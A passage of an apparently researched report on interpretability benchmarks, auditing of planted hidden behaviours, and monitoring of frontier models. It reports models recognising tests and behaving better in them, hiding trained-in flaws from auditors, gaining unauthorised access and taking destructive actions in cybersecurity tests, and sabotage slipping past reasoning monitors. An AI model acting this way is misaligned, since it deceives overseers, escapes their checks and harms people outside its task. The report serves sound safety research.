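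Cao and colleagues' work on dictionaries with parent and child features shows why an outside basis for a test matters. Earlier researchers had called one feature the parent of another if it was active whenever the other was. By that test, a feature for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", was the parent of a feature for political parties, because it happened to be weakly active on the same words. Cao and colleagues also required both features' directions to point towards the child's concept. The correction is sensible, but their training method also pushes features to meet this requirement, which gives their dictionaries an advantage on the new measure. Their results on older tests that other researchers devised are better evidence.

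### SAEBench and the limits of reconstruction scores

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders of seven designs, mostly on Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. They scored each one on eight measures. Two are familiar: loss recovered, and how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a description. Another measures feature absorption. The other five test what someone can do with the features:

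- Sparse probing finds the few features that best identify a property of a text, such as its sentiment, and measures how accurate a classifier is when it uses only those.
- RAVEL changes features to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, and checks that it still thinks Parisians speak French.
- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has confused profession with gender. It removes the features most closely linked to gender and measures whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.
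- Targeted probe perturbation removes the features for one category and checks that classifiers for the other categories still work.
- Unlearning suppresses features to remove knowledge of biology while leaving other knowledge intact.

Good reconstruction did not reliably predict good results on the other measures, so a researcher who chose a dictionary by its reconstruction score could easily pick one poorly suited to their task. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka dictionaries reconstructed activations slightly worse than TopK ones but scored best on five of the eight measures. Enlarging dictionaries from about 4,000 to 65,000 features generally improved loss recovered and the description scores, but it worsened absorption in almost every design and the removal of spurious correlations in most.

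The ranking also depended on the model. Matryoshka's advantage in removing spurious correlations disappeared in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such a small model may represent concepts like professions too weakly for the test to work. If so, scores could rise from one model to the next because the models represent concepts more clearly, even if the dictionaries are no better.

SAEBench's published results date from March 2025. Researchers can run the same tests on newer dictionaries, but an audit by one of the benchmark's contributors suggests that some of the resulting trends would be unreliable. The audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), checked six of SAEBench's measures, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five.

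Chanin first scored the same dictionary five times with different random seeds. With the newer version of sparse probing, a difference of 0.008 between two dictionaries was reliable. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 features removed, the difference had to be 0.083, and the average score was only 0.094. One dictionary would therefore have to score almost twice as high as another for a single comparison to be reliable.

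Chanin next checked whether scores rise as a dictionary trains. With 500 features removed, the scores for targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal both fell during training, as if training made the dictionary worse. Chanin also used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, which made it possible to construct an ideal dictionary from those features. The spurious correlation removal test ranked this ideal dictionary below 11 of 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both measures. These results weaken part of the case for Matryoshka dictionaries, since spurious correlation removal was one of the tests on which they had the clearest lead.

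Most new designs differ only slightly from older ones, and the audit's most discouraging results concern such small differences. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of the seven were measures of reconstruction, which are precise but predict usefulness poorly. On many of the other scores, a different variant came first in each of the three training runs. A series of small reported gains on such measures could be mostly noise.

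### AxBench and simple baselines

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries with methods that do not use one. It took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope features, which should have favoured the dictionaries, and tested two sizes of Gemma 2. A language model wrote texts containing each concept. Some test texts without the concept were deliberately difficult, using a related word in a different sense.

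The detection score in the table is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a judge model gives each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent English. The overall steering score, also between 0 and 2, is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The steering columns average the scores from the two layers that Wu and colleagues tested in each model.

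| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in a prompt | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction trained for both tasks) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Dictionary feature, chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
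| Dictionary feature, chosen using examples | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Counting words | 0.91 | not tested | not tested |

Difference in means is a very simple method. It averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the labelled dictionary features at both detection and steering. Using labelled examples to choose the feature nearly closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering.

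Counting words did nearly as well as the best dictionary features without looking inside the model. Wu and colleagues point out that word counts exploit regularities in text written by a language model. The detection scores may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem of how well any method captures the model's internals.

The steering results are more relevant to whether interpretability is keeping up with frontier models. Prompting improved by half from the smaller model to the larger one, while steering with dictionary features hardly changed. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but if larger models keep getting better at following instructions, the gap between prompting and steering will widen unless steering improves too.

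Bad labels caused some of the dictionaries' poor results, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by relabelling Gemma Scope features with the tags that people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". A feature matched a tag if it was active on posts with that tag and rarely on others. With these labels, steering performed nearly as well as LoRA but still worse than prompting. They also argue that the comparison with prompting is somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions.

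Their reply shows that some features steer much better than AxBench suggested. But they first discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the output and then kept only the 50 best matches, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled their concepts from the whole list. The two results therefore can't be used to measure progress over time, even though both use AxBench's scoring. AxBench itself still covers only two models from one family, at one point in time.

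### Probes and Google DeepMind's negative result

Dictionaries face their toughest competition in detection, because a probe takes little compute and is often very accurate. Kantamneni and colleagues found in 2025, according to Chanin, that probes built on dictionary features did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. This held when examples were scarce, some labels were wrong, or the test data differed from the training data, all conditions in which a few meaningful features might have been expected to help.

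Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result in March 2025. Dictionaries did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful intent. This is a good test because companies have reason to want this done whatever they think of dictionaries, and they could easily use probes instead. Lack of expertise is unlikely to explain the result, since several team members had helped create Gemma Scope. The team announced in the report's title that it was giving research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

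The best argument for dictionaries is that they can find concepts nobody thought to label, whereas a probe needs labelled examples, so someone must already know what to look for. Wu and colleagues make a version of this argument and suggest that the two approaches could complement each other. Google DeepMind also kept working on dictionaries and released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later. The result is strong evidence against using a dictionary to detect a known problem when labelled examples are available. It is much weaker evidence about finding unknown problems, which would need a test where researchers aren't told what to look for.

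The choice of baseline can also reverse the conclusion. In SAEBench, every dictionary clearly beat a classifier limited to the same number of individual activation entries. A dictionary feature can therefore be a better summary than any single entry but a worse detector than a probe that uses all of them.

### MIB, the closest to a series

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is the benchmark that comes closest to measuring change over time. It has fixed tasks, public leaderboards and a hidden test set. The tasks include the two-name sentences from the GPT-2 study, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B.

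One track compares methods for finding circuits. Each method proposes circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections upwards, and the benchmark measures how closely each circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer. The main score is the average shortfall or excess across all sizes, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits reproduced none of that preference until they included the whole model would score about 0.75. Circuits chosen at random score between 0.68 and 0.75.

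*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, November 2025) reported a second round on the same tasks. Three teams entered eight methods in this track. The table gives some of the results.

| Task and model | Random circuits | Best in first round | Best new entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two names, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Two names, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
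| Colours, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Easier science, Gemma 2 2B | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Harder science, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.74 | 0.18 | none |

The easiest tasks have almost no room left for improvement on this score. The science questions tested on Llama have more, but nobody entered a new method for them. Arad and colleagues say that gaps in the entries may reflect limited memory, time or access to chips. The series could therefore stall because too few entrants have enough computing power, even if methods keep improving.

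A low score does not guarantee that a method has found the right connections. To check this, Mueller and colleagues trained a model with a known circuit for the two-name task and scored methods on the chance of ranking a true connection above a false one. The best method scored 0.81, well above the 0.44 for random choice but well short of a perfect 1. Testing every connection individually, which should be the most exact approach, scored only 0.28. The researchers suggest this may be partly because the method runs slowly, which limited the number of examples, and partly because it tests connections one at a time.

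In the second track, researchers look for where a model represents a particular quantity. For example, a model that adds 17 and 25 might store the fact that it has to carry a one. Researchers replace the part of the activation that they think stores this with its value from 30 plus 47, where there is nothing to carry. If they have found the right part, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

Distributed alignment search, which trains directions for the quantity in question, usually did best. Dictionary features did no better than the individual entries of the activation. When the quantity was the country a city is in, the trained directions in Gemma 2 2B produced the expected answer 57% of the time on average across layers, compared with 53% for individual entries and 49% for dictionary features. No method located the carried one in Gemma's addition better than chance, so the model may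 not add by carrying.

In the second round, one team raised the average score for countries in Llama 3.1 8B from 58% to 70% by adding curved transformations to the trained directions. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible methods might be able to find almost any quantity, including ones the model does not use. The higher benchmark score might therefore come from the search tool learning the task.

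MIB's two rounds, seven months apart, begin a series of measurements, but both used the same models, the largest of which has 8 billion parameters. MIB can therefore show that methods are improving on fixed models, but not that they are keeping up with the frontier. Newer tests such as *CE-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for dictionaries, add new measures without extending existing ones. Running one of MIB's tasks on a recent large model each year would be more useful for measuring the gap between interpretability and frontier AI.

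### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a measure of how well researchers understand learned computation should score it much lower than a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries on each normal model and on several randomised versions, including the model before training and a copy with all its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained ones.

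A language model then described 100 features from each dictionary. To score each description, a judge used it to decide whether the words marked in a passage were the ones on which the feature was active. In many settings, trained and random networks had similar scores, as well as similar results on several measures of reconstruction. The scores fell to about chance only in a further control, where the researchers fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word.

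This is probably because text is highly structured before any model processes it. A rare word such as "serendipitous" produces a distinctive input, and random layers can keep it distinctive. A dictionary can then learn a feature for the word, and a judge will find the feature easy to describe. Heap and colleagues showed in small artificial networks that random layers can preserve such structure and perhaps strengthen it, but they did not establish which effect explains their main result.

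Another measure did separate trained from random models. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In random models, most features responded to only one or a few words at every layer. The dictionaries for trained models had therefore learned something extra that the average description score did not reveal. The study covers only one family of models, and the description scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest ones.

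This is a serious problem for any trend built on description scores, because the scores rose with model size in the random networks too. A plot of the scores against model size would rise even if no model had learned anything. In the invented example below, the raw score improves while the part that depends on training shrinks.

| | Older, smaller model | Newer, larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Score for the trained network | 0.70 | 0.85 |
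| Score for a random copy | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Difference | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Comparison with a random network cannot show how much of a loss-recovered score comes from learning, because a random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations makes no meaningful difference. Researchers can instead compare the trained dictionary with a random one on the same trained model. Chanin reports that Korznikov and colleagues did this in 2026 and found that dictionaries with random features matched trained ones on description scores, sparse probing and tests that edit the model's behaviour.

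### A checklist for a claimed advance

These five checks are a reasonable minimum before treating a new result as progress:

- **Baseline:** Does the method beat the cheapest alternative for the same job, given the same labelled examples? For detection that means a linear probe and a word count, and for steering it means a prompt. The lead should also be larger than the variation between random seeds.
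- **Control network:** What does the same procedure score on a copy of the model with random weights? The difference between the two scores matters more than either score alone.
- **Held-out inputs:** Did the researchers test on material they had not used to choose features, labels or steering strengths? MIB's hidden test for the two-name task, for instance, uses names and objects that do not appear in the public data.
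- **Intervention test:** Does changing the part in the original model have the predicted effect and leave unrelated behaviour alone?
- **Size of model:** Does the result hold in at least two sizes of the same model family, and how far behind the frontier was the larger one when the researchers tested it?

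## Testing whether the tools find problems in real models

Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems in models, which does not require explaining most of their parts. Detection is also easier to test than understanding, because researchers can plant a flaw in a model and see whether investigators find it. So far, tools that examine a model's internals have revealed things about several of Anthropic's models that the models' outputs did not show, but on the main auditing benchmark these tools helped less than better ways of questioning the model did.

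### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model, and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. The organisers know what the flaw is, so they can score every attempt. If the flaw had arisen by itself, nobody would know how many auditors had missed it.

Anthropic ran the game that Amodei cited as a sign of progress. According to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), the organisers taught a model about supposed errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. The organisers then trained the model to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that the training had never rewarded. It had apparently acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models.

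Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. All three had the model's weights and its training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and it failed. Access clearly matters, but the game is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and a team can search training data without looking inside the model.

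### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) turned the game into a benchmark. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or favouring a particular country. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Further training taught them not to admit the behaviour. For the versions trained on documents, the stronger of two methods reduced the rate of admission under direct questioning from about 51% to about 2%.

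An AI agent audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and the researchers varied its other tools. At the end of each run it submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded about 37% of the time. The two best tools raised this above 50% without using the model's internals. Both had a second model write many varied prompts, ran the audited model on them and gave the agent the results. The best internal tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In one group of models that had learned from documents, it beat chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours, and for opposition to AI regulation it raised the success rate from 0% to 88%. Sparse autoencoders helped less. Internal tools helped mainly with the models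 that were easier to audit.

Two cases show what each kind of tool can do. One model opposed AI regulation, but only when policy came up. An agent that could only chat with the model never discovered this in the versions trained more strongly against confessing. The agent then received a list of the dictionary features most active on 50 generic prompts. Several concerned AI governance and regulation, so the agent knew where to look. Another model always gave enthusiastic feedback, but only to Anthropic researchers. An agent found this by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model wrote lines in which the user claimed to work at Anthropic, and when the agent sent those lines back, the model responded with praise. This method works when the trigger appears in what the model writes, but a carefully hidden trigger might not appear there.

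Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using an agent, whether each tool's output contained the answer. Tools that passed this check often failed to improve the audits. Agents typically used a good tool five to ten times and then returned to ordinary conversation. They also followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour without recognising it as the flaw. Better auditing agents might therefore make better use of the same tools.

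The success rates are weak evidence of how far to trust an audit of a real model. They varied greatly with how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and a flaw that arises during ordinary training may be harder or easier to find than any of the planted ones. Every model in the benchmark has a flaw, so the test does not penalise an auditor who always reports one, and an audit can succeed even if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. If 10 of 200 models had a hidden flaw, for example, an auditor who found half of the flaws and wrongly reported one in a fifth of the clean models would be right in only 5 of 43 reports.

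| | Auditor reports a flaw | Auditor reports none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 models with a flaw | 5 | 5 |
| 190 models without one | 38 | 152 |

Only 5 of the 43 reports are right, so someone has to investigate every one. A clean result lowers the chance that a model has a flaw from 5% to about 3%, which is hardly enough to change a decision about release.

### What Anthropic found before release

The 2025 assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the clearest success. Nanda, Smith and colleagues write that the model had a misalignment rate of 0% on Anthropic's existing alignment tests because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction in the activations that represented awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction, the measured rate rose to about 8%.

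The true rate remained unclear. It could be higher than 8%, because subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness. It could also be lower, because changing activations can itself cause bad behaviour, and Nanda, Smith and colleagues call ruling this out a core difficulty. But the 0% figure was wrong, and Anthropic would have had trouble showing that from outputs alone. Dictionary features did no better than the single direction, despite all the work put into them.

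*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that was applied to Claude Opus 4.6 using two copies of the model. One copy turns an activation into a written description, the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and training rewards both for accurate rebuilding. The descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but didn't write this, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. On a benchmark built around an intentionally misaligned model, auditing agents with this tool beat the baselines, even without access to that model's training data.

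That training rewards descriptions only for being useful to the second copy, whether or not they are true. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the first copy may invent thoughts the model never had. Confirmation by independent methods resolves this for the published cases, but it doesn't help someone who reads thousands of descriptions and cannot check each one.

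In April 2026 Anthropic estimated which dictionary features influenced the actions of Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability* lists some of the features' labels, including "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature that is active on stories about guilt may also be active when the model does something wrong, but this does not establish that the model has anything like guilt.

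Anthropic reported in June that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive. This finding is useful because a model that misunderstands a rule needs different training from one that disregards it.

According to a summary of the same system card by Digital Applied (2026), the model showed signs of knowing it was being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of cheating the grader was high. It almost never mentioned this in its written reasoning. In real deployment, the figure was about 3%. The awareness affected how the model presented its work, for instance by leading it to add caveats, but didn't change the code itself. The difference between the two rates suggests that developers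 can't assume a model behaves in use as it does in training.

All these assessments come from one company, which chose the questions and the cases to publish. They also did not prevent serious incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet, although the models had been told it was not. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and came across the fourth while assembling transcripts for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

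The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another incident in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations.

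In all five cases, the first evidence came from transcripts or outside testers. Anthropic's interpretability researchers then helped investigate why the models had acted as they did. A simple way to measure detection would be to record which method first found each serious problem in a released model. By that measure, internal tools have so far been better for diagnosing problems than for finding them.

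### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic changed its assessment because the disclosure of these incidents had made it less certain. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

One central claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that broadly affects a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Four individually weaker arguments support this claim. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones each lead it to consider such misalignment unlikely. Experiments with deliberately bad training and the training the current models actually received each lead it to consider such misalignment somewhat unlikely.

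The four arguments are probably not independent, so together they are weaker than four independent arguments of moderate strength could be. A model that recognises tests could mislead the alignment assessment, and similar models could have misled the earlier assessments that form part of the experience with previous models. The risk report lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

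METR gave an outside opinion in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

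The review was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and did not test the models. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing. The review is still the best outside evidence on how much assurance current methods give, and it counts against the hope that interpretability is closing the gap. If the risk is low mainly because the models have limited capabilities, each more capable model will give less reason for reassurance unless detection or training also improves.

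### Written reasoning as a weaker guide

A monitor can often catch a bad plan by reading a model's written reasoning. According to Digital Applied's summary, no sabotage by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got past such a monitor on the software test closest to real use. When an added instruction stopped the models from narrating what they were doing, undetected sabotage rose to 9.2%.

Newer models may need no such instruction. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results concern frontier models released in late 2026, and both suggest that written reasoning is becoming less useful for monitoring. They do not establish a rate of decline, because each developer compared only particular models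 of its own.

When a model can do more of its reasoning within its layers, less of that reasoning appears in the transcript, and monitoring depends more on activations. Tools that read activations could therefore improve from one year to the next while developers get worse overall at catching problems.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, introduced in 2026, is a tool for reading unwritten reasoning. It translates an activation from the middle of the model into a ranked list of words. The older logit lens does this by applying the model's final step, which turns the last layer's activation into a score for every token, to an earlier layer:

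logit lens scores = W × norm(h)

Here h is the activation, norm is the model's own rescaling step and W is its table for scoring tokens. The method assumes that a middle layer represents concepts in the same directions as the last one. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, defines the Jacobian lens as adding one step before the other two:

Jacobian lens scores = W × norm(Jh)

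J is a table of how much each number in the final activation changes when each number in h changes slightly. These values differ from text to text, so researchers average them over many token positions. Each layer has its own table.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and a middle layer represents Texas with the first while the last layer uses the second. If raising the first number by 1 in the middle layer raises the second by 2 in the last layer, J turns an activation of (3, 0) into (0, 6), and "Texas" gets a high score. The logit lens would leave the activation at (3, 0) and miss "Texas". On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a good lens should show "Texas" partway through, even though the model writes only "Austin".

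Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes an experiment testing whether Claude uses the representations that the lens finds. Researchers altered Claude's internal representation of Spanish while it processed a Spanish passage. Claude's answer to a question that depended on identifying the language changed to Victor Hugo, a French writer, but Claude still continued the passage in good Spanish. The lens had found a representation that Claude uses to answer questions about the language, but a separate mechanism, which the lens alone would not reveal, seems to handle the writing.

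The lens can also return only tokens in the model's vocabulary, so it poorly captures ideas that take a sentence to express. Averaging discards information specific to one context. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, the logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, and more data did not reverse the result. The method may work only in larger or newer models, but nobody has shown at what size or generation it starts to work.

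One known weakness is that some token positions give very noisy values, which corrupt the average. To address this, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted activations into clusters and computed a separate table for each. They then combined the tables using learned weights, which mostly discarded the bad clusters. In their tests, this version more reliably revealed the intermediate facts a model used in its reasoning. They present the work as preliminary.

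### Neurons as detectors and steering tools

Most tools for detection and steering need a trained dictionary or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's Fellows Program, tested whether a model's own neurons could be used for both tasks without either. Their companion study had found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons for each task based on the passages that activate each neuron, its automated description and the words that the Jacobian lens reads from its output.

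In open-weight models, the chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This agrees with Google DeepMind's comparison of probes and dictionaries. Neurons are more useful when a problem is new and nobody has collected examples of it yet.

Steering went better. Researchers added a neuron's output vector to the residual stream to push the model towards a concept, and this changed behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

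Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a model before and after further training. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including planted triggers. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) takes a similar approach with a model's weights. It isolates the main direction in which training changed them and finds the implanted behaviour concentrated there. Such comparisons are promising because the auditor does not need to guess the flaw in advance, but they require an earlier version of the model without the flaw. Outsiders rarely have one for a closed model, and one may not exist if the flaw arose early in training.

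Shone and Dunlap's most practical result concerns unlearning, or training a model to forget hazardous knowledge. They examined public models that had supposedly forgotten how to carry out cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, using something like a hidden trigger. A model would score low on questions about cyberattacks in either case, so a developer who relied on such a test could release a model that still contained the knowledge.

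### Why two leading teams changed direction

Google DeepMind's team described its turn to "pragmatic" interpretability in December 2025. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of highly capable AI, chooses a measurable task that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first. It cites the exposure of Sonnet 4.5's hidden misalignment as one of its main examples, because this worked with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

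Disappointment was an important reason. The team spent much of 2024 improving how well sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, but later concluded that nobody knew what use it was to lower the error if it remained substantial. They learned more from practical tasks, such as comparing the autoencoders with probes. Nanda, Smith and colleagues also saw no sign that reconstruction error would go away, or that frontier models designed to be readable would become affordable. Meanwhile, the important behaviours increasingly involved long reasoning and tool use over many steps, which most existing methods struggle to handle.

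They described full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, not as useless. Nanda had sounded more pessimistic in an interview that September. Robert Wiblin, the podcaster who interviewed him, said Nanda saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

Lindsey's account of Anthropic's change in December 2026 puts more weight on immediate need. The company has to explain incidents, catch misbehaviour during training and use, and anticipate how training will affect later models. The team now focuses on monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalise.

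Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on the GPT-4 dictionary and on weight-sparse models, argued in late 2025 for continuing to seek full understanding. A model that shares its developers' aims and one that only pretends to may act identically in every test, but researchers who understood the mechanism could tell them apart. Gao also cited progress in finding simpler and more faithful circuits. His own group used its understanding of a small model to predict correctly that long lists would confuse it, but nobody has done this for a frontier model's reasoning.

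Readers of Nanda, Smith and colleagues' post disagreed about how science advances. One argued that judging research by its expected impact discourages breakthroughs, since Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs that way. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more narrowly that interpretability takes extra effort, and that if every project has to beat methods that skip that effort, researchers will keep whatever wins, whether or not it explains anything. The AuditBench results support this concern, because a team that followed them strictly would spend most of its effort generating better prompts.

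Google DeepMind made its decision in good part because its main method performed poorly when the team tested it on useful tasks. Anthropic's decision owes more to urgency, given the incidents and the decline of written reasoning as a source of evidence. The case that the decisions reflect a maturing field is weaker. Interpretability teams can now answer questions that developers need answered before a release, which they could not do in 2020, but their best-known success came from one of their simplest tools. If both teams keep concentrating on detection, other groups will have to do more of the work on coverage. Without much higher coverage, an audit that finds no problems will remain weak evidence that a model has no hidden flaw.

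## Comparing the people, money and compute on each side

Two of the leading teams are concentrating on catching problems, so progress on explaining models depends more on who else is working on it and how much they can spend. The number of full-time interpretability researchers grew from a handful in 2020 to between about 120 and a few hundred in 2025, while the compute used in the largest known training run grew about 1,700-fold. Interpretability has therefore fallen behind in resources, but much of its research needs little compute, so resources are a poor guide to how fast understanding is growing.

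### What gets counted twice

Some researchers work on both sides. In April 2024 Anthropic announced a small working group on model architectures that are easier to interpret. Its members would belong to both the interpretability team and the pretraining team, which builds new models, so adding the two teams' head counts would count them twice. People also move between the sides. Emmanuel Ameisen, lead author of *Circuit Tracing*, says in Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability* that he used to fine-tune Anthropic's commercial models and that the engineering skills carry over.

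Funding rounds must be converted to yearly amounts before they can be compared with yearly spending. A start-up that raises $7 million and spends it over two years spends an average of $3.5 million a year. Anthropic has invested in interpretability start-ups, so counting both its investment and the start-ups' spending of it would count the same money twice. The price paid for a company isn't research spending, because it goes to the company's owners.

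The frontier side has the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI rents most of its chips from cloud companies, so adding its compute bill to those companies' capital spending counts some of the same data centres twice. Industry totals also include much that has little to do with frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to uses such as recommendation systems and smaller developers' models. Even a single developer's total covers answering customers' questions as well as research and training.

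### How many people work on interpretability

| Date | Full-time positions | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 to 10 | A later recollection of "a handful" |
| End of 2022 | At most about 7 at Anthropic | 2024 team size minus the people hired in 2023 |
| April 2024 | About 50 | Anthropic researchers' estimate |
| September 2025 | 122 to 167 | Staff of known organisations |
| December 2026 | 155 to 370 | Extrapolation |

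The 2020 figure is the weakest. In his introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Wiblin said that mechanistic interpretability probably had a handful of people five years earlier and potentially had hundreds now, but he didn't say how he estimated either number. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a model's internal computations, so his 2020 figure probably leaves out many of the academics who were training probes on BERT.

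Chris Olah and four colleagues published the first careful estimate of the field's size in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of April 2024. They estimated that it had perhaps 50 full-time positions, including 17 on their own team. The team had hired ten people in 2023, so if nobody left, it had at most seven at the end of 2022.

The range for September 2025 comes from a tally of AI safety organisations, based mainly on their websites. The ten organisations classed as interpretability groups had about 122 full-time staff, including 40 at Anthropic, 29 at Goodfire and 15 at Transluce. That was about a fifth of all technical AI safety staff in the tally. The tally puts each organisation in only one category, so the 122 excludes Google DeepMind and OpenAI, although both do interpretability research. Adding all 45 of their technical safety staff gives 167, which includes some people who work on other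 things.

Both ends of the range could be too low. The tally covers only organisations that focus on AI safety, so it misses many university researchers. It can also undercount the groups it covers. For example, it lists ten people at one university centre, but a member of the centre estimated 18.

Many more people take part without a full-time position. Mehta's *Goodfire* (2025) reports that more than 200 researchers in 15 countries used Goodfire's tools at a hackathon in November 2024, seven months after Olah and his colleagues counted about 50 positions. Short training programmes also produce many papers. Counting authors would therefore make the field look much larger than counting jobs would, but an author may have spent only a few weeks on a paper.

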